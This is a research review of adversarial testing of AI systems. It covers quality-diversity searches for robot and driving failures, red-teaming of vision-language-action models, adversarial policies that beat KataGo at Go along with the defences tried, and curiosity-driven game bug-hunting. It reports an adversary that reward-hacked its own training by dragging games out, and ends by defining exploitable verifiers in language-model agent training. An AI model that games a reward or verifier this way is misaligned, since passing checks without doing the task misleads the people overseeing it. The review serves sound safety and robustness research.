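The search found this failure even though neither axis of the grid measured whether the bottles were in line. The researchers suggest starting with rough measures, examining the failures, adding new measures based on them, and searching again. This approach is limited because the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of measures. With twenty intervals per axis, a grid with two axes has 400 cells and a grid with five has 3.2 million.

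### Predicting which scenarios are worth simulating

The joystick runs lasted seconds, but a longer task can take minutes to simulate, so 10,000 simulations take a lot of computing time. *Surrogate Assisted Generation of Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios* (Bhatt, Nemlekar and colleagues, 2023) addresses this with a surrogate model, a neural network that predicts the outcome of a scenario without simulating it. In the paper's main example, a person labels packages while a robot arm stamps them. The method repeats the following loop.

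1. A quality-diversity search fills a temporary archive with scenarios that the network predicts will be slow and different from one another.
2. A repair program moves any misplaced objects by the smallest total distance that makes the scenario physically possible.
3. The simulator runs a selection of the repaired scenarios, and the true results go into the permanent archive.
4. The network trains on those results and the loop starts again.

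At first the network predicts badly and the search exploits its errors. The simulator then runs the scenarios the search finds, and training on the true outcomes corrects those errors. The search also penalizes scenarios that need repair, which keeps it from drifting towards impossible ones.

Bhatt and colleagues compared two versions of this method with random search, MAP-Elites and a newer relative of MAP-Elites, using 10,000 simulations for each. Both versions produced better archives than the other methods in two of three test set-ups. In the third they did no better than MAP-Elites. They saved computing time only on the packaging task. With the short joystick runs, training the network took more time than it saved.

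The new method also found failures among nearly perfect users with well-separated objects, where MAP-Elites had found none. A designer with only the MAP-Elites map could have assumed that region was safe.

Bhatt and colleagues recreated four of the failures on a real arm, with a person copying the simulated user's movements. In one, the robot set off towards the package the person was also about to pick, recognised the conflict late and had to go back to another. In a second, it guessed the person's goal correctly but came so close to its joint limits that it had to stop and plan a new path. Because the person followed a script, these trials show that the failures can happen but not how often. Some other failures came from faults in the simulator, such as the simulated arm being unable to reach packages that the real one could.

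### Finding a football program's blunders

The same approach works on programs that play games. Samvelyan, Paglieri and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Agent Diagnostics for Robustness via Illuminated Diversity*, describe a method called MADRID and use it to test TiZero, which had trained for 45 days and was the strongest program then available for a simulated 11-a-side football game. Each scenario was a starting position for 20 players and the ball. The grid had 8,160 cells, one for each combination of 160 areas of the pitch where the ball could be and 51 reference programs (48 earlier versions of TiZero and three simple bots).

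MADRID scores a position by regret, an estimate of how much better TiZero could have done:

regret = V(reference, TiZero) − V(TiZero, TiZero)

V(A, B) is 1 if A scores the first goal against B, −1 if B scores it, and 0 if nobody scores within 128 steps (a full match has 3,000). MADRID averages each estimate over four repetitions. If a reference player scores from a position in which TiZero, playing against itself, does not, the regret is 1. This addresses the problem of blame that Koren and colleagues encountered in their pedestrian-crossing study, because a hopeless position, where the reference player also fails, has no regret.

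On random positions, TiZero was stronger than all the reference players. In about 90% of the positions MADRID found, a nominally weaker reference player did better than TiZero, and reference players scored against it about 70% of the time. TiZero passed to teammates who were clearly offside, shot into its own goal when not under pressure, and could not stop an opponent who walked with the ball.

These percentages probably overstate the search's success a little. The game is partly random and the archive keeps the highest of many four-run averages, so some positions may be in it by luck. Some may also never arise in a match, because the search moves players at random. Samvelyan and colleagues left retraining TiZero on its blunders to future work. Anne, Turati and colleagues (2026) point out in *Tournament Informed Adversarial Quality Diversity* that methods like this search only one side of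 a contest, so they cover only the opponents that the experimenter picked.

### Red teaming robots that follow written instructions

The newest robot controllers are vision-language-action models, which take camera images and an instruction such as "pick up the bowl next to the plate" and output movements. They do very well in the settings they trained on but often fail when someone moves a lamp or the camera. *Red-Teaming of Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Environment Generation* (Zhao, Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2026) uses a quality-diversity search method called Q-DEG to find such failures and then train the models to avoid them.

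Q-DEG starts from ten simulated pick-and-place tasks and keeps each instruction fixed. It varies 25 numbers that set the positions of the objects and light, the position and angle of the camera, and the colours of the table and reflections. A repair program then makes the smallest change needed for the scene to match the instruction. For example, if the instruction mentions a bowl next to a plate and the search has put them far apart, the program moves them back together.

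The robot attempts each environment four times. An environment's score is the share of attempts that fail, but it scores zero if all four fail, because the researchers wanted successful attempts to train on. As a result, Q-DEG's search avoids environments where the robot always fails. Some of these are unfair tests, such as those where the camera points somewhere useless, but others may be the ones a safety inspector would most like to see.

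In the earlier studies, people chose the axes of the grid. Q-DEG instead takes the activity inside the robot model just before it chooses its first movements, compresses it to two numbers, and uses these as the axes of a 100 × 100 archive. Two environments count as different if the model's internal response to them differs. The designer doesn't have to guess which differences matter, but the two numbers keep only about half of the variation, and a cell no longer has a plain meaning such as "close together". The method also needs access to the model's internals, which an outside tester may not have.

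To steer the search, each cell has a threshold t, which starts at zero. A new environment with failure rate P earns P − t, and then the threshold rises:

t ← (1 − α)·t + α·max(P, t), with α = 0.1

If three environments in a row landed in the same cell with a failure rate of 0.75, they would count as improvements of 0.75, then 0.675, then about 0.61. In plain MAP-Elites, the second and third would bring no improvement. The gradual decline lets the search work on a promising cell for a while before moving on, and still rewards rarely visited cells.

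Zhao and colleagues tested three models, π₀-FAST, OpenVLA-OFT and π₀.₅. They compared Q-DEG with random changes close to the standard set-up and with CMA-ES, which searched only for high failure rates. Each method had 3,200 attempts across 800 environments, so even Q-DEG could have filled at most 8% of a 10,000-cell archive. The result is better thought of as a varied sample of failures than as a complete map.

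All three methods found hundreds of environments in which a model sometimes failed and sometimes succeeded. The researchers measured the variety of these environments by using a separate image-recognition model to compare the opening camera views. Q-DEG's environments were the most varied for all three robot models. CMA-ES found about as many failures as Q-DEG for two of the models, but they clustered around a few set-ups. For π₀.₅, the hardest model to make fail, Q-DEG also found more failures. A fourth method, which sampled evenly from all the allowed settings, mostly produced environments that were too hard, and yielded 0, 29 and 179 usable ones for the three models. The variety score is a fair check because the search did not optimise it directly, but two scenes can look different and still cause the same mistake.

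The team then retrained each model on its own successful attempts in the difficult environments, mixed with some of its original training data, and tested it on environments held back from training. The table shows success rates in percent before and after retraining with Q-DEG.

| Model | Standard tasks | Held-back random set | Held-back CMA-ES set | Held-back Q-DEG set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π₀-FAST | 96.8 → 89.6 | 29.2 → 48.7 | 27.9 → 29.8 | 54.8 → 56.1 |
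| OpenVLA-OFT | 96.2 → 93.8 | 56.3 → 78.1 | 45.8 → 75.8 | 47.2 → 69.1 |
| π₀.₅ | 98.4 → 95.6 | 77.4 → 88.1 | 55.0 → 58.0 | 38.0 → 81.8 |

Before retraining, the models failed on 2% to 4% of attempts at the standard tasks and on 45% to 62% of attempts in the Q-DEG environments. Like the collision counts for ACAS X, the Q-DEG figures are not real-world failure rates.

Retraining helped in all nine comparisons on difficult environments, but by very different amounts. π₀.₅ gained almost 44 points on the Q-DEG set, while π₀-FAST gained just over one point there and lost seven on the standard tasks. The evidence that diversity itself helps is strongest for OpenVLA-OFT, which averaged 79.2% over the four test sets after retraining on the Q-DEG environments and 70.1% after retraining on the random ones. For π₀.₅, the average was 80.9% with Q-DEG and 79.1% with CMA-ES. The researchers give no error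 margins for these rates.

They also tested π₀.₅ on a real arm, with two bowl-grasping tasks and 20 trials per model on each task. A trial counted as a success if the gripper closed around the rim of the correct bowl; the robot did not have to lift it. The version retrained with Q-DEG succeeded more often than the other models, which tended to reach for the same wrong spots.

### How varied is a set of driving tests, and how complete?

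*CaDRE* (2024) applied quality-diversity search to driving, using recorded traffic to build an archive of dangerous scenarios. Far more can vary on a road than on a tabletop, so developers need to know how different their test scenarios are from one another and how much of real driving they cover.

*Assessing the Quality of Concrete Scenarios Generated from Scenario Classes* (Putze, de Graaff and colleagues, 2026) treats a scenario as a record of every road user's position, velocity and acceleration at each moment. It measures the distance between each pair of records in a collection and combines these distances into one diversity score. According to the paper, earlier work had compared scenarios in pairs without scoring whole collections.

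The score depends on the distance measure. Suppose two scenarios are identical except that a car cuts in two seconds later in one of them. They will be far apart under a measure that compares the same moments in both, but almost the same under dynamic time warping, which stretches and squeezes time to line up two records. Whether the later cut-in is a new test depends on the car being tested.

A collection can be diverse and still leave out cyclists, so developers also try to measure coverage. *WM-Cov* (2026) gives a typical formula. It sorts scenarios along six dimensions, such as the type of interaction and the type of failure, and divides each dimension into bins:

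Cov_d = (bins of dimension d that the tests reach) / (all bins of dimension d)

Cov = α · Σ w_d · Cov_d + (1 − α) · Cov_pair

Here w_d is the weight of dimension d, Cov_pair is the share of selected pairs of bins that the tests reach, and α sets the balance between the two parts. If a set of tests reaches 90% of the single bins on average and 30% of the pairs, its coverage is 78% with α = 0.8 but 42% with α = 0.2.

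The formula is sensible, but other researchers choose different dimensions. *A Survey on the Applications of Generative Artificial Intelligence in Automated Driving* (2025) also scores coverage on six dimensions, including road type and regional diversity, but they overlap only partly with the six in *WM-Cov*. It acknowledges that its score includes subjective judgments. *STADA* (2026) instead measures how thoroughly tests exercise formal rules about how a car should behave over time. *Assessing behaviour coverage in a multi-agent system simulation for autonomous vehicle testing* (2025) lists coverage of scenarios, situations and requirements as separate criteria. According to *A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving* (2026), the field does not define "scene", "situation" and "scenario" consistently.

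The choice of bins also depends on what the simulator can reproduce. In *Scenario Generation for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems Using Real-World Failure Records*, Parashar and Fan (2026) took the promising approach of building tests from US records of crashes involving automated vehicles. They grouped crashes into 20 clusters and wrote one test for each. But the clusters include only 235 of the 2,295 recorded crashes, about a tenth. These were the crashes that had a readable description and in which both parties were going straight or turning, because the simulator could easily reproduce those movements. Of the 235, 214 happened at intersections.

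A deeper obstacle is that nobody has a complete list of what can happen on a road to check the tests against. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) warns that full coverage may be impossible, however much data is collected. *Generative AI for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Song, Ye and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 91 studies, still describes adequate coverage as a major challenge. In *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), a study of testing at several companies, practitioners reported no established method for deciding when coverage is sufficient. A filled archive can therefore show that no crash was found in, say, 500 combinations of speed and distance, but it can't show that the system has been tested enough.

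### The same environments as training material

An environment that exposes a system's weakness is also good for training it. Nikolaidis suggested in the 2024 review that archives of failures could serve as training data, and the Q-DEG experiment is direct evidence that they can. A robot that still finds the bowl when the lighting changes is both safer and more useful.

Because the models learned from their own successes, they became more reliable only at tasks they could already sometimes do. None learned a new task, and they got slightly worse at the standard versions of the tasks.

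Larger gains might come from curricula, in which a search keeps supplying new environments as the agent improves, as POET does. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (Samvelyan, 2024), a doctoral thesis, covers both uses. One chapter presents MADRID, and another presents MAESTRO, which trains agents on pairs of environments and opponents with high regret to make the agents more robust and general. The thesis tests MAESTRO on laser tag and car racing, two simulated games that are far from a test of general ability.

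In three cases, the testers borrowed from people who were trying to build better agents. MAESTRO appeared in 2023 and MADRID in 2024, and POET was published before Fontaine and Nikolaidis tested their robot arm. *Deep Surrogate Assisted Generation of Environments* (2022), the forerunner of the packaging study, cites earlier open-ended learning work that had already combined making environments with training agents. Spillover could also go from testing to development, since the USC group publishes its algorithms and a software library for them. *QD-MAPPER* (2024) uses one of those algorithms to test route-planning programs for groups of robots, and cites earlier work that used quality-diversity search to design warehouse layouts for robots. Designing warehouse layouts is a modest commercial benefit, far from a more capable general-purpose AI.

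## Adversarial policies against the Go program KataGo

MADRID could place the ball and the players anywhere on the pitch before play began, but an opponent in a real match has to reach a damaging position through play. An adversarial policy is an agent trained to do this, with rewards for making one particular opponent fail. It need not be good at the game in general.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained adversarial agents against KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. They expected KataGo to be unusually hard to exploit, so a successful attack would suggest that many other systems are vulnerable too. At about the same time, another team made KataGo play badly by adding two stones to the board, but Wang and colleagues point out that an attacker who can add stones has easier ways to win. Their own adversaries could only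 place stones in turn or pass, like any player.

### Go and KataGo

Two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19 × 19 grid. A player captures a connected group of enemy stones by filling every empty point next to it. The game ends when both players pass in succession, and whoever controls more of the board wins.

KataGo, which the programmer David Wu published in 2019, learned by playing against itself. Its neural network gives a probability for each next move and an estimate of the chance of winning. A Monte Carlo tree search, similar to the one that tested ACAS X, uses both to look ahead. The number of "visits" per move measures how much it searches. During training, the network learns to predict the moves that the search chose, so it gains some of the benefit of looking ahead, and the next round of search starts from a better network.

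Wang and colleagues estimate that the version they attacked plays like a weak professional without search and better than any human with more than about 128 visits. Its training took the equivalent of at least 15,881 days on one Nvidia V100 GPU.

### Victim-play

Wang and colleagues trained a new network by having it play against a fixed copy of KataGo, a method they call victim-play. In self-play, a program learns from both sides of each game, but this network learned only from its own moves, because learning from KataGo's moves would have taught it to imitate KataGo.

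The adversary also searches ahead, which requires a guess at the opponent's replies. In self-play a program can use its own network for this, since the opponent is a copy of it. Here that guess would be wrong, so wherever KataGo is to move in the search tree, the algorithm runs KataGo's network and draws a move from its output. Where the adversary is to move, it follows the move c with the highest value of

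V(c) + α · π(c) · √(S − 1) / (1 + S(c))

V(c) is the average estimated value of the positions explored after c, and π(c) is the probability that the adversary's network gives to c. S is the number of positions explored from this point, and S(c) is the number explored after c, both excluding unfinished positions where KataGo is to move. The constant α sets how strongly the search favours less-explored moves. This version treats KataGo as playing without search. A more accurate version runs KataGo's full search at each of KataGo's turns, but that multiplies the computation by KataGo's number of visits, so the researchers mostly used the faster version.

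In the threat model, the attacker can run KataGo's network on any position but can't read its weights. The adversary therefore started from random weights. This encouraged it to look for weaknesses, whereas a copy of KataGo might have just become a slightly better KataGo. But a random network loses almost every game against a strong one, so it has few wins to learn from. KataGo's training method helped with this problem because it also trains the network to predict things like who will own each point on the board, which the network can learn from lost games.

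The other part was a curriculum. KataGo's old versions are public, so the adversary first played a weak early version and moved on to a later one each time it won more than half its games. Once it could beat the latest version playing without search, the researchers raised KataGo's search in steps from 2 visits per move to 131,072, now requiring a 75% win rate before each step.

### The pass attack

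The first adversary took 20.4 GPU-days to train, or 0.13% of KataGo's training compute, and won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. It claimed one corner and left a few stray stones in the rest of the board, which KataGo dominated. KataGo passed, the adversary passed too, and the game ended. Under the computer scoring rules, a player gets no points for an area that contains enemy stones, so KataGo lost. In a sample of 250 games, KataGo passed and lost 247 times. After its last move, it predicted a win by 134.5 points on average, when it was one move away from losing by 86.

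Human players would have agreed that the stray stones were dead and removed them before scoring, so some observers suggested that KataGo was only following human custom. Wang and colleagues reply that they had switched off the optional features that make KataGo play this way, and that it lost under rules it had trained on. I think this was a real error, though a shallow one, since the attack failed completely once KataGo used 32 visits.

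The researchers then patched KataGo so that it could not pass until passing could no longer change the result. The pass adversary lost all 1,000 games against the patched version, but the patch introduced a new weakness. Go has standoffs, called seki, in which whoever plays first loses stones, so the right move can be to pass. Another adversary learned to steer the patched program into these standoffs, although it lost to the unpatched one.

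### The cyclic attack

Repeating the training against the patched KataGo produced a different attack. This training took 2,223 GPU-days, which is 14% of the compute that went into KataGo, or 10% by a later, higher estimate of KataGo's compute. The table shows how often this adversary won when the adversary used 600 visits per move.

| KataGo's visits per move | Version | Games | Adversary's win rate |
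|---|---|---|---|
| No search | Patched | 1,048 | 100% |
| 4,096 | Patched | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| 4,096 | Unpatched | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | Unpatched | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | Unpatched | 50 | 72% |

The last two rates come from 50 games each and could be off by a dozen percentage points. At ten million visits, KataGo takes over an hour per move on good consumer hardware.

The adversary opens with poor moves, and in a game the team's Go expert analysed, KataGo put its chance of winning above 90% before move 10. The adversary then sets up a small group of stones, which KataGo surrounds with a chain that closes into a ring. While KataGo plays elsewhere, the adversary surrounds the ring from outside. A human would see the danger and could escape by capturing the small group inside. KataGo typically rates its chance of winning above 99% for most of the game, and its estimate often collapses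 only one move before the adversary captures the ring.

More search helps KataGo, but only up to a point. The expert took ten positions from lost games in which KataGo still had a winning move. With the 1,600 visits used in those games, KataGo chose the wrong move in all ten positions. With 500,000 visits, it found a winning move in eight of them. The fully trained adversary compensated for deeper search by setting traps further ahead. The researchers took five positions from games the adversary had won against KataGo at a million visits and gave KataGo a billion visits on each. KataGo chose a losing move every time.

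### Beating KataGo and losing to beginners

The adversary is a weak Go player despite its 97% win rate against KataGo. One of the researchers, a novice, beat both adversaries. The team also put the cyclic adversary on a public Go server for a month, where it played over 2,300 games and earned a ranking of about 17 kyu, a beginner's level. Its search modelled human opponents as KataGo, which may have hurt it a little, but the researchers doubt that a better model would have changed the result much.

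The adversary beats KataGo and KataGo beats strong professionals, but amateurs beat the adversary, so the results are non-transitive. If the adversary won through general skill, it would also beat the people KataGo beats. It doesn't, so its wins must come from something specific to KataGo. Wang and colleagues used non-transitivity to test whether they had found an attack, since an ordinary program trained for longer could also beat KataGo.

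The result casts doubt on the common hope that self-play produces programs that are hard to exploit. In an idealised form, self-play converges to a strategy that no opponent can exploit, and some researchers had argued that games like Go become more transitive as players improve. A program's exploitability is how much better the best possible opponent does against it than perfect play guarantees. Nobody can calculate this exactly for Go, which has about 10¹⁷² possible states, but any adversary's win rate gives a lower bound. Two perfect players who swap colours would each win half their games, so a 97% win rate means that KataGo's exploitability at that level of search is at least 47 percentage points.

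### Transfer to other programs and to people

The cyclic adversary had trained only against KataGo, and its search predicted KataGo's replies even when it played other programs. It still won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo, both of which are superhuman. These win rates are low, but the best human players almost never beat such programs.

Humans transferred the attack to other Go programs much better than the adversarial network did. Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, learned it by studying the game records. Without computer help, he won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo bot that was unaffiliated with the team and was the strongest then on the server. He also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, which would let a human professional beat practically anyone, and he beat both KataGo and Leela Zero at 100,000 visits. Other players have since used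 the attack on ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero, Sai and FineArt. FineArt is closed-source, so this shows that an attacker can find a weakness in a public program and use it on a private one.

### Three defences

Go should be an easy setting in which to make a program robust, because the rules are fixed, an attacker has few options each turn, and a novice can learn to avoid the cyclic trap in minutes. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up by an overlapping team, tested three defences by training new adversaries against each. The table gives the adversaries' win rates. Compute is the total used to train the adversary, including the earlier adversaries it started from, as a share of the compute used to train the defended program.

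| Defence | Attack | Compute | 512 visits | 4,096 visits | 65,536 visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-made positions, December 2023 | Gift | 6% | 91% | – | – |
| Hand-made positions, December 2023 | Cyclic | 13% | – | 65% | 27% |
| Hand-made positions, May 2024 | Larger cyclic | 9% | – | 75% | 56% |
| Nine rounds | Cyclic, from the ninth round | 26% | – | 59% | 42% |
| Nine rounds | "Atari" cyclic, from an early adversary | 5% | 81% | 4% | – |
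| Nine rounds | "Stall" cyclic, from the original adversary | 9% | 91% | 5% | – |
| Vision transformer | Cyclic | 467% | – | – | 78% |

In December 2022 Wu began starting 0.08% of KataGo's self-play training games from hand-made positions in which a cyclic attack was already under way. The original adversary gradually stopped winning. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary for another 1,155 GPU-days, and it won 47% of 400 games against the hardened KataGo at 4,096 visits.

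Tseng and colleagues attacked a version of KataGo that had a full year of this training. One of their adversaries found the gift attack, which involves no ring. KataGo gives up two stones, and the adversary captures them. KataGo then needs to capture a stone back, but a rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids the move, so a dead group of the adversary's stones comes back to life. They note that the gift would not have helped KataGo even without the rule.

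That adversary also exploited a flaw in its own training. The researchers ended training games after 900 moves and scored the board as it stood, and the adversary learned to drag games out to the limit. When they counted such games as losses, the share reaching the limit fell from 59% to 22%. It fell to zero only after they penalised a game that reached the limit more heavily than the worst possible defeat. Like the noisy television, this is a case of reward hacking, here by an agent meant to find faults in another system.

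In February 2024, Wu added positions from both new attacks to KataGo's training. By May, the gift attack's win rate had fallen from 91% to 0% at 512 visits, and the cyclic attack's had fallen from 65% to 3% at 4,096 visits. Tseng and colleagues then trained an older cyclic adversary for only 293 more GPU-days. It won 75% of its games against the May version, using a larger ring of stones.

Tseng and colleagues next automated attack and defence over nine rounds. In each round, KataGo played 18% of its training games against the latest adversary and the rest against itself, and then the adversary trained against the improved KataGo. Each new version of KataGo soon beat the adversary it had just trained against in more than 95% of games at 256 visits, and it also beat all the earlier adversaries. Training the adversaries took 5,114 GPU-days, about 18 times the 282 used to train KataGo.

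The adversary from the ninth round, which KataGo had not trained against, still won 42% of its games at 65,536 visits. Two more adversaries, trained without the intermediate versions, beat the final KataGo at 512 visits but rarely at 4,096, so the training did make the program harder to attack. It also made KataGo somewhat weaker in ordinary play, as the undefended version beat the final one in 66% of games.

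One of these two adversaries passes on its first few moves. *Iterated adversarial training*, a page on the project's website, says it is not clear what this accomplishes, so a search can find a weakness without anyone learning why it exists.

KataGo and the other vulnerable programs almost certainly all used convolutional networks, which analyse the board by combining information from small neighbourhoods. Wu had suggested that such a network might learn a local rule for whether a group is safe, and that this rule fails on large rings. A vision transformer can relate distant parts of the board directly, so Tseng and colleagues trained one from scratch through self-play. It won two of three games against professionals. *Adversarial policies in Go*, the project's main website, rates it just short of superhuman at 32,768 visits.

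The transformer lost 78% of its games to an adapted cyclic adversary, even with 65,536 visits. The original, unadapted adversary beat it in 2.5% of games at 512 visits. Convolution is therefore not the cause of the vulnerability, or at least not the only one. The transformer was small, though, and the researchers don't rule out that a much deeper one would do better. Most of the 467% in the table is compute used for the original adversary. The adaptation took about 409 GPU-days, compared with 563 for the transformer.

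### Poor generalisation and too little variety

Tseng and colleagues point to two gaps, poor generalisation in defences and a lack of variety in training. A person who can defend against one ring attack can defend against them all, but KataGo learned to handle the rings it had seen and then failed on rings with a slightly different group inside. A program that plays only a copy of itself meets an opponent with the same blind spots, so nothing pushes it into the positions it misjudges. After ruling out convolution as the cause, they suggest this lack of variety as the likely remaining explanation, but they haven't tested it directly.

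They suggest finding attack methods that need less compute, so that a program can train against many more attacks, or replacing self-play with methods that train a population of different players. They are cautiously hopeful about the first, because defending against any single fixed attack takes little compute.

The nine rounds of the automated contest produced little variety. Each adversary started from the previous one, and all nine used rings. The researchers found the two attacks that looked most different, the gift and "atari" attacks, by deliberately starting from an early adversary that had not yet learned the ring. Neither team used a quality-diversity archive, with cells for ring size or type of trap, for example. That seems an obvious thing to try, though filling the archive could take a lot of compute, since each adversary took hundreds or thousands of GPU-days. Samvelyan argues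 that MADRID needs much less compute because it trains no adversary.

### KataGo since 2024

Wu has kept developing KataGo. Its May 2026 release, described in *Bunch of bugfixes yay, and better Metal for MacOS* (2026), added experimental support for training transformers. An October 2025 release added an optional cache for people who use KataGo to analyse games. If the user plays a line forward until KataGo finds a good move it had missed, the program can use what it found when the user steps back. This helps with blind spots that a person has already found.

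In the summer of 2026 the Go analysis service AI Sensei reported that KataGo had moved to a transformer design. Its article *Transformers are here better analysis for everyone* says the new design will misread complicated fights less often at about the same speed. The article reports no test against the cyclic attack, and the experiment by Tseng and colleagues is a reason not to assume that the new design solves the problem.

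Two events that summer suggest that KataGo's ordinary and worst-case strength still differ widely. According to 台灣大紀元's *圍棋第一人 申真諝2：1擊退AI* (2026), a Taiwanese news report, the world's top player, Shin Jin-seo, beat KataGo by two games to one in July. Shin started with a two-stone advantage and seems to have won with ordinary good play. In August Ke Jie, who has won eight world titles, explained on a livestream how to beat the best programs by playing like an idiot, even after giving them nine stones. 凤凰网's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026), a Chinese news report, quotes Ke as certain that the trick would have beaten AlphaGo. Nobody has tested that claim, and Ke gave no game records, so his remarks are weak evidence about the current KataGo.

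### Opponents that would rather sabotage

Victim-play suits Go because the game is zero-sum. In a cooperative task, an adversary can lower its partner's score just by refusing to cooperate, which teaches the partner nothing.

*Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (Lauffer, Shah and colleagues, 2025) restricts the adversary to strategies that are a best response to at least one strategy its partner could have played. In the paper's example, one option takes a point from both players whatever the partner does, so an unrestricted adversary always chooses it. The restriction rules it out because it is never a best response. The adversary must then pick a move that would make sense with a different partner, and its partner learns to mix two strategies, which guarantees an average of at least 0.5 against any sensible teammate. The restriction changes nothing in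 a game like Go, where beating the opponent is already rational.

To train such agents, Lauffer and colleagues pair the adversary with a second agent, a manipulator. The adversary tries only to do well with the manipulator, which learns to play in ways that lead the adversary into habits that expose the real partner's flaws. The researchers discard the manipulator after training. In several cooperative test games, this method found flaws without sabotage.

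### What the same training method produced

KataGo became superhuman through the kind of self-play that also produced AlphaGo's novel moves. Wang and colleagues kept most of KataGo's training method but froze one player and changed how the other searched. This produced an adversary that exposed KataGo's weakness but has no other obvious use. It plays like a beginner, and its skill doesn't carry over reliably to other versions of KataGo. The cyclic adversary did badly against an early version, and as the pass adversary specialised in the latest network, its win rate against an older one fell to about 22%.

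The method's new parts, such as running the opponent's network during the search, help against a fixed opponent whose network the attacker can query, but offer little to someone who wants a stronger general player. The defences did not make KataGo stronger either, and the nine rounds made it weaker.

The vision transformer is the closest thing to capability spillover here. To test a defence, Tseng and colleagues built what they describe as the first professional-level Go program of that type, two years before KataGo adopted transformers. Their program was slower to train than a convolutional one and weaker for the same computing time, so it gave others little reason to adopt the design. Other researchers were trying transformers in Go at about the same time, and a transformer-based version of the chess program Leela Chess Zero had already won a computer chess cup.

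## Curiosity-driven agents that hunt for bugs in games and training environments

The adversaries trained to attack KataGo were rewarded for winning, and each settled on one kind of trick and repeated it. A studio testing a new video game instead wants to find every wall that players can walk through and every gap where they get stuck, and no score in the game guides an agent to these places. Curiosity-driven agents suit this work because they earn reward for going where they have rarely been.

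The environments in which AI companies train language-model agents have bugs too. An agent that stumbles on one can earn reward for using it, and training then makes the agent more likely to use it again.

### Covering a map at Electronic Arts

In *Improving Playtesting Coverage via Curiosity Driven Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Gordillo, Bergdahl and colleagues (2021) describe an experiment at the games company Electronic Arts. They built a map 500 metres square with elevators, climbable walls and ledges that a player can reach only by several jumps in a row, and they planted bugs in it. For example, they removed a collision box, the invisible shape that stops a character from passing through an object, from one wall.

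The curiosity bonus depends only on where the agent is. The program keeps a list of visited points. If an agent is more than five metres from every point on the list, its position becomes a new point. Otherwise the program adds one to N, the number of visits to the nearest point. The reward is

R = 0.5 · (1 − N / 500)

so the first visit to a point earns almost 0.5, the 250th earns 0.25 and the 500th earns nothing. A noisy television can't trap this agent, because a flickering screen doesn't change the agent's position. On the other hand, the agent earns nothing for trying different actions in the same place. In a game with doors and keys, it would find a bug that depends on carrying the wrong key only by accident.

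The researchers ran 320 agents at once, all training one neural network. Each agent played for a minute and then restarted at a previously visited point, usually a rarely visited one, so it could explore beyond a hard climb without repeating it. The agents covered about 90% of the map in 24 hours. Agents that acted randomly under the same restart rule reached only the easy areas.

To turn coverage into bug reports, a designer draws a boundary around the area where players should stay. The program records the path of any agent that crosses it, unless an earlier path crossed at nearly the same spot. One recorded path went through the wall with the missing collision box. Others exposed bugs that the team hadn't planted. Agents got stuck between two objects until the physics engine flung them into the sky, and the slope at one corner let them climb a wall that should have required the elevator.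 The program also tallied where runs ended, which exposed all the traps the team had planted and one unintended trap.

Gordillo and colleagues argue that scripted bots do worse than their agents because the bots usually follow a navigation mesh, a map of the surfaces where characters are supposed to walk, while players find bugs by leaving those surfaces. This is plausible, but they compared their agents only with random play. Ferdous, Kifetew and colleagues (2025) later found, in *Curiosity Driven Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for 3D Game Testing*, that several cooperating curious agents covered more of a 3D game than one did, and in less time.

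### Winning and exploring at once

Some bugs lie behind difficult tasks, such as a crash that happens only after the player has beaten a strong monster. An agent trained only to explore may never get that far, while one trained only to win may take the same route every time. *Wuji* (Zheng, Xie and colleagues, 2019) trains game-playing neural networks by reinforcement learning and evolves them, selecting for both progress towards winning and exploration. Methods that select for two goals usually keep any network that no other network beats on both, so a network that plays badly but reaches unusual places can be kept.

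Zheng and colleagues first studied 1,349 real bugs from four commercial games and used them to write four oracles, which are automatic checks for whether something has gone wrong. According to *Using Reinforcement Learning for Load Testing of Video Games* (2022), their testing tool, Wuji, looks for crashes, places where the player gets stuck, unbalanced difficulty and states that the game's logic should rule out. In tests on a simple maze game and two commercial games, Wuji found three previously unknown bugs, which the developers confirmed.

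In a later comparison, researchers and developers at the Chinese company NetEase put 76 real bugs back into five of its games and gave each of five automated testers 12 hours per game. Wuji found the most bugs, but only about 23% of the 76. A standard learning program that pursued the game's own rewards found more bugs when it also had a curiosity bonus. Another learning program without the bonus still beat random play in every game, so curiosity was not the only thing that helped. In a tower defence game, random play reached the most states, perhaps because the rewards had drawn the learning programs towards finishing missions.

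Newer testers use language models instead of training a player for each game. *Leveraging LLM Agents for Automated Video Game Testing* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) describes one called TITAN. It receives a short description of the game's state, chooses among actions that make sense there, and reviews its screenshots when progress stalls. TITAN completed 95% of 20 tasks in two commercial online role-playing games and found 15 bugs, four of them previously unknown. The best results from other automated testers were 82% of tasks and nine bugs. A tester that prefers sensible actions could miss bugs that only senseless actions trigger, although TITAN also tracks which parts of the game it has covered.

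Developers were sceptical of the earlier generation of automated testers. For *Towards Automated Video Game Testing*, Politowski, Guéhéneuc and Petrillo (2022) showed 12 developers summaries of seven research projects, including those of Gordillo and Zheng. All 12 tested their games by hand, without scripts, so automated testers usually have to outperform a person. The survey is tiny and predates language-model testers, but its main criticism still applies. Many researchers report how well their agent plays and leave someone else to decide which of its behaviours were bugs.

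*Reward-Adaptive Iterative Discovery* (2026) presents a way to find bugs that look like normal success. In the ice hockey game *NHL26*, it trains agents to score on a high percentage of their shots while behaving differently from one another, which is close to quality-diversity search. A shot that nearly always goes in spoils the game for human players, but it counts as a good shot in training.

### A coding task that rewards cheating

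Companies train language-model agents in much the same way. The agent attempts a task, a program called a verifier checks the result, and training reinforces whatever the agent did when the check passes. Let V(s) be 1 if the verifier accepts a submission s, and let C(s) be 1 if s really does the task. The reward is exploitable if

∃s : V(s) = 1 and C(s) = 0

that is, if at least one submission passes without solving the problem.

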